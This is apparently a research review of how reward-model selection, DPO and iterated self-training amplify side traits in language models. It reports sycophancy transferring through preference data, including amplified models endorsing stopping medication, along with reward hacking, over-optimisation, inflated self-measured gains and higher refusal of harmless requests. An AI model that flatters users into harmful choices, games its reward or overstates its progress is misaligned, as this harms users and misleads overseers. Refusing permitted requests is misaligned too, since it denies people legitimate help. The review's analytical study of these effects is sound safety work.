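The experiments of Aden-Ali and Hu show that someone can deliberately plant a trait by selection, but not that a reward model does this by accident when it selects for quality. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence on selectors that aren't meant to plant a trait, though for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs.

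They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the tokens in a pool of about 300,000 examples. One selector kept examples that were hard for the model to predict (high loss), one kept examples that a judge or reward model rated highly, and one selected for a wide range of topics. In the last row of the table, an added penalty keeps the selected examples similar to the whole pool in features such as style and refusals.

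| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average tokens | Sycophantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| With balance penalty | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

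The quality selector is the most similar to a reward model. The model trained on its selections had the best task score, but it also wrote longer answers and refused 50% more harmless requests than the model trained on random examples. In the selected data, long answers were 1.68 times as common as in the whole pool, and refusals and similar safety language were 1.47 times as common, which helps explain both changes. Balancing only the topics left most of the added length, but the full penalty removed most of it and barely lowered the task score.

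The selected data does not always predict the direction of a shift, although Zeng and colleagues say it does. The loss selector also picked more examples with refusal language, yet its model refused fewer harmful requests. The sycophancy differences are small too, and the results table gives error ranges only for the task score. The changes in length and in refusals of harmless requests are more convincing. Both involve features that anyone could count in the data, so these are ordinary side features rather than hidden traits.

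### A trait that nobody selected for

The closest case to an accidental hidden trait comes from OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, which each combine a strong model's response with a weak model's. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 factual questions and 11 ways of objecting to measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The 7-billion-parameter model did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

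No chosen response in the DPO data abandoned a correct answer to please the user. Only 4% of the pairs came from longer conversations, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the matching rejected ones. A model trained only on pairs from these two models gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

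Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This agrees with the log-ratio formula of Pukdee and colleagues, in which preference training learns how much more likely a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. However, larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so a larger ratio usually comes with a larger gap in ability, and the correlation cannot fully separate the two.

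Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect. Selecting the most sycophantic pairs by logit-linear selection made students barely more sycophantic than selecting pairs at random. In the vector picture, this is expected if nearly every pair leans slightly towards the trait, because any large subset then adds up to much the same direction. Measuring the teachers' behaviour before generating the data, and choosing two that differ little in sycophancy, would be more useful than filtering pairs afterwards.

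The problem here comes from which models wrote the responses, so the result does not directly apply to scoring samples from one policy. A second part of the OLMo 3 data, in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, is a little closer to that case. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge looking for quality tends to choose responses from more capable models, which are often more sycophantic.

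The argument that ordinary selection by a reward model adds bias is mostly theoretical. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are over-represented among the high-reward responses of the starting policy. This can happen even if the reward model wasn't designed to reward sycophancy, as long as it gives sycophantic responses slightly higher scores on average.

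Selection can favour a trait even when its correlation with the score is very small. If the earlier length calculation is repeated with a correlation of only 0.05, the best of 16 samples has more of the trait than the worst in just 55% of pairs, which nobody would notice by reading them. Over 10,000 pairs, however, the average difference in the trait is more than ten times its standard error, so the data consistently push training toward the trait. Whether this changes behaviour depends on how strongly the other differences in the data compete with it, which this calculation does not measure.

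*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* gives a similar analysis for a simplified class of policies. It shows theoretically that preference training can lead these policies to rely on side features even with unlimited data, so more pairs of the same kind would not remove the bias. To address this, it proposes training on ties as well.

Other evidence counts against blaming preference data in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly the training data of three open models aligned with an internal direction for sycophancy. Preference data scored clearly higher than supervised data only for OLMo 3. The two were nearly equal for SmolLM3, and preference data scored about the same or lower for Tülu 3. This agrees with Blank and colleagues, who found that the official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy in the trained Tülu 3 model. When they rebuilt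 Tülu 3's pairs with the two Qwen teachers, sycophancy more than doubled, so the risk depends on how developers obtain the pairs. Running SALVE on best-versus-worst pairs chosen by an ordinary reward model, with random pairs from the same samples as a control, would directly test for accidental traits.

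## Repeated rounds of sampling, selection and training

Many developers train in rounds, as in repeated West-of-N, where each trained model generates the responses for the next round of selection. A side feature too weak to notice after one round could become a problem if every round strengthened it. Whether a small bias grows depends on which model each round starts from and how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

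### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write and score responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading an answer out of five. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded each response three times. They then paired the best and worst responses to each prompt and trained the current model on these pairs with DPO to produce the next model.

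In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length. The win rates were not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers may explain part of the gain. They left open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop. They had no comparison run that restarted from the original model, so the growth in length could come from compounding across rounds or from more training.

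*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in this loop improve together and become more alike, so later pairs provide less training signal. Its method takes the rejected responses from the initial model and uses a next-generation model to help pick the chosen ones. With the same computing resources, this raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.7% to 29.4%. The method restores the contrast within each pair, but that contrast now reflects every change since the initial model, including unwanted ones.

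### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models train on their predecessors' outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted one of seven traits in a starting model:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call bliss
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
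- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- cynicism about human nature
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice

GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring trait strength and coherence out of 100 each. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score.

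Two of the three training regimes were supervised. In one, each new model learned from its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In the other, it learned from free-form documents its predecessor wrote, as a small-scale imitation of training on internet text. Each round normally restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the text.

Under both regimes, the trait mostly faded or stayed about the same. With documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new examples per round, but it almost vanished when they planted it with 26. With larger training sets, bliss persisted for up to 20 rounds without growing.

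Roe and colleagues then repeated the supervised runs in which the trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same model with the trait planted in it, and in 1 of 170 runs that retrained that model. The second figure makes the growth look slightly more fragile than it is, because retraining sometimes failed to plant the trait, which left nothing to amplify.

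Chance probably explains much of this pattern, since the growth occurred mostly with small training sets. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. A small training set can therefore overstate the trait by luck, and the next model learns to show it more often.

### Continuing from the last model

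The third regime used DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After planting the trait, Roe and colleagues took the chosen responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each round used 40 to 160 pairs and continued training from the latest model.

Here the traits grew across a wide range of settings. Bliss and lucky grew strongly, reaching an extreme level in some runs. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model.

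When each round restarted from the original model, the trait's growth mostly disappeared. The exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

The log-ratio formula for reward models helps explain the difference. The chosen and rejected responses come from two different models, so they are independent given the prompt, and DPO pushes the policy towards whatever the newer model does more often than the original. Let $b_j$ be the logarithm of how much likelier the model after round $j$ makes a response than the original model does, leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt. If a round of training adds $k$ times the previous difference to its starting model, then

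$$b_j = k\,b_{j-1} \;\text{ (restarting)}, \qquad b_j = (1+k)\,b_{j-1} \;\text{ (continuing)}$$

With $k = 0.5$, five rounds of restarting shrink the difference to 3% of its original size, while five rounds of continuing multiply it by 7.6. Continuing amplifies the difference for any positive $k$, but restarting does so only if $k$ is above 1.

Restarting may be a weaker safeguard when each round trains for longer. With unlimited data and training to the exact minimum of the DPO loss, $k$ equals $1/\beta$. Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4, which would make $k$ at least 2.5, enough for the trait to grow even with restarts. Their runs were far from that minimum because each made a single pass over a small dataset. The exception above fits this explanation, although the simple formula does not explain why growth stopped after the second round. It may have stopped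 because a fixed amount of training can move a model only so far from its starting point.

Continuing from the latest model does not by itself make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting and found no significant amplification. Supervised training only copies the previous model, while DPO, as in delta learning, can make the trait stronger than it is in the chosen responses.

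### Growth with and without a loss of coherence

When a trait did grow under supervised training, the answers usually became incoherent. One model trained to be lucky reached nearly the maximum trait score by writing almost nothing but good-luck emojis. Models trained to be hopeless repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defence, because people would probably notice such an obvious failure.

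Sycophancy was a partial exception. Some amplified models became repetitive in their praise but stayed fluent, and they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

DPO models stayed more coherent. Their coherence scores fell sharply only in a few runs with aggressive settings, though their sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. In most of the lucky runs, the number of plausible next words also rose as the trait grew, so the models were not just repeating one stock answer. Roe and colleagues therefore consider continued DPO the most worrying of the three regimes and suggest limiting how many rounds build on one another.

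No scorer compared the responses in these experiments, so they do not test selection. The newest model's answer was always chosen, as if users always preferred the latest version. In a best-versus-worst pair, by contrast, both responses come from the same model. Training on such pairs pushes the model toward a trait only if the trait correlates with the score, whether or not it has grown before. The DPO results also come from one small model.

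### Restarting when a scorer selects

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward model and policy training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it.

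Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest pairs. Resetting the policy to its supervised starting point each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Over-optimisation generally shrank each round as the reward models improved, though a little remained after four rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round.

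When training restarts each round, the policy has to regain earlier improvements from the data and the reward model. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting limits how far the policy can be optimised.

### A bias that comes with quality

Restarting the policy cannot remove a bias that the preference data reintroduce in every round. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a starting model they had trained so that its better responses tended to contain an unwanted feature, which was a harmless keyword in the main test. Because they created this link through training, the experiment doesn't show how often such a link arises naturally.

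The labels rewarded quality, and this also favored the feature because the two were correlated. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses with the feature from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The share also rose when outside reward models selected the responses, even though those models scored the version without the keyword higher when two responses were otherwise alike. When the researchers removed the link with quality, the share did not grow under best-of-N. A better scorer would not have solved the problem in this case, because the responses with the feature were in fact better, as the scorer had rated them.

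Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds. In each new round, they sampled four responses to every prompt from the best earlier policy and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the new best-versus-worst pairs to the old ones, retrained the reward model, and trained the policy again from the initial model.

The feature spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, despite the restarts. The preference pairs caused it to spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth.

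| Which responses have the feature | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.2% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| Both | 3.1% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
| Neither | 55.6% | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Once nearly all of a policy's responses have the feature, most batches contain only responses that have it. If 95% of responses have it, for example, all four samples in a batch will have it 81% of the time. Both responses in a pair selected from such a batch have the feature, so the reward model learns nothing about the feature from that pair.

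Further rounds therefore diluted the bias in the data without correcting it. In every round, when only one response in a pair had the feature, that response was chosen more than 99% of the time. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, which Hahm and colleagues attribute to the strong link between quality and the feature. To separate the two, developers would need good responses without the feature or poor responses with it. More rounds of sampling from the same policy are unlikely to produce many of either.

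### Measured gain and true gain

Even if no side feature grows, repeated selection can make progress look larger than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions while their weights stay fixed. In each round, the model proposes four new versions of its instructions, tests them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version.

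Suppose the true effects of the candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, and each candidate's measured effect has its own error with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed and the questions are fresh, the best of $K$ candidates appears better than it is by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. All the candidates are compared with the same current instruction, so they also share an error, which averages zero on fresh questions.

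For example, suppose $s$ is 6 percentage points, $e$ is 8 points, and the average candidate is 5 points worse than the current instruction. The best of four then has an average measured gain of 5.3 points but a true effect of −1.3 points. With sixteen times as many questions, $e$ falls to 2 points, the measured gain falls to 1.5 points, and the true effect rises to +0.9 points. Candidates this bad are realistic, since Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, most later rewrites made performance worse.

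The main hypotheses were written down before the experiments were run. With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a later experiment, Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that already worked reasonably well. In TREC, the model classifies questions, and in Banking77 it classifies messages from bank customers.

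| Task | Selection questions | Gain on those questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 14.8 points | −1.5 points |
| TREC | 256 | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |

With 16 questions, the loop appeared to make steady progress but made essentially none. A larger selection set reduced this exaggeration but did not always produce a better final model. In the planned experiments, it increased the true gains on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

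### Testing on fresh questions before accepting a change

The formula suggests picking a candidate on one set of questions and accepting it only if it also wins on another, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Hu and Tang examined single decisions with 16 fresh questions, keeping whichever candidate scored best lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average. Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half avoided that loss, mainly by accepting fewer changes.

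Over whole runs, however, the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points below the simple keep-if-better rule (standard error 1.2). Splitting 16 questions leaves eight for each step, so each question is worth 12.5 points and the test misses many real improvements. The runs also reused the same questions in every round, so the confirmation half was fresh only in the first round.

Hu and Tang tried drawing new questions every round in one setting, and it did not help. With new questions, the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when they reused the questions, and the loop accepted twice as many changes. This may be because a lucky instruction keeps its inflated score when the questions stay the same, so a new candidate has to beat that score. New questions would remove this barrier and give every harmful candidate another chance to be accepted by luck. The comparison had only three runs per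 method, so it is weak evidence against new questions in general.

The case for using fresh questions to measure progress is stronger. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average exaggeration, which was 10.8 points for loops with 16 selection questions, and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error can still hide a real gain of a few points, and they estimate that detecting such gains would take a few hundred questions.

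### From selecting instructions to selecting responses

The winner's curse affects selected responses too, but developers have different options for reducing it. They can measure an instruction's accuracy more precisely by adding questions, whereas a reward model usually gives the same response the same score each time, so scoring it again adds no information. Yuan and colleagues could average three grades because their judge's grades varied, but averaging would not remove a consistent preference for long answers.

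New questions with known answers test an instruction independently. New prompts scored by the same reward model test whether the policy's improvement carries over to them, but the scores still contain the reward model's biases. An independent test of selected responses therefore needs both new prompts and a different scorer, preferably people or a reward model trained on different preference data.

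The effect of scoring errors also depends on the number of selections. Hu and Tang's loop accepts one instruction at a time, so a single score that is high by chance can decide the outcome. A preference dataset contains thousands of selected responses, so random scoring errors matter less than errors that favour the same feature in every pair. A held-out accuracy test can miss these consistent errors if the feature doesn't affect accuracy.

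Their method applies most directly when a developer chooses between whole models. Yuan and colleagues made such a choice within each round. They saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and used Claude 2's judgements on 253 prompts to decide when to stop. The chosen checkpoint's score on those prompts is probably somewhat too high, so its gain should be measured on other prompts.

For side features, each new model must also be compared with the original model, not just with the previous round's model. If answers grow by 3% per round and the test can detect only changes above 5%, every round passes, but after ten rounds the answers are 34% longer.
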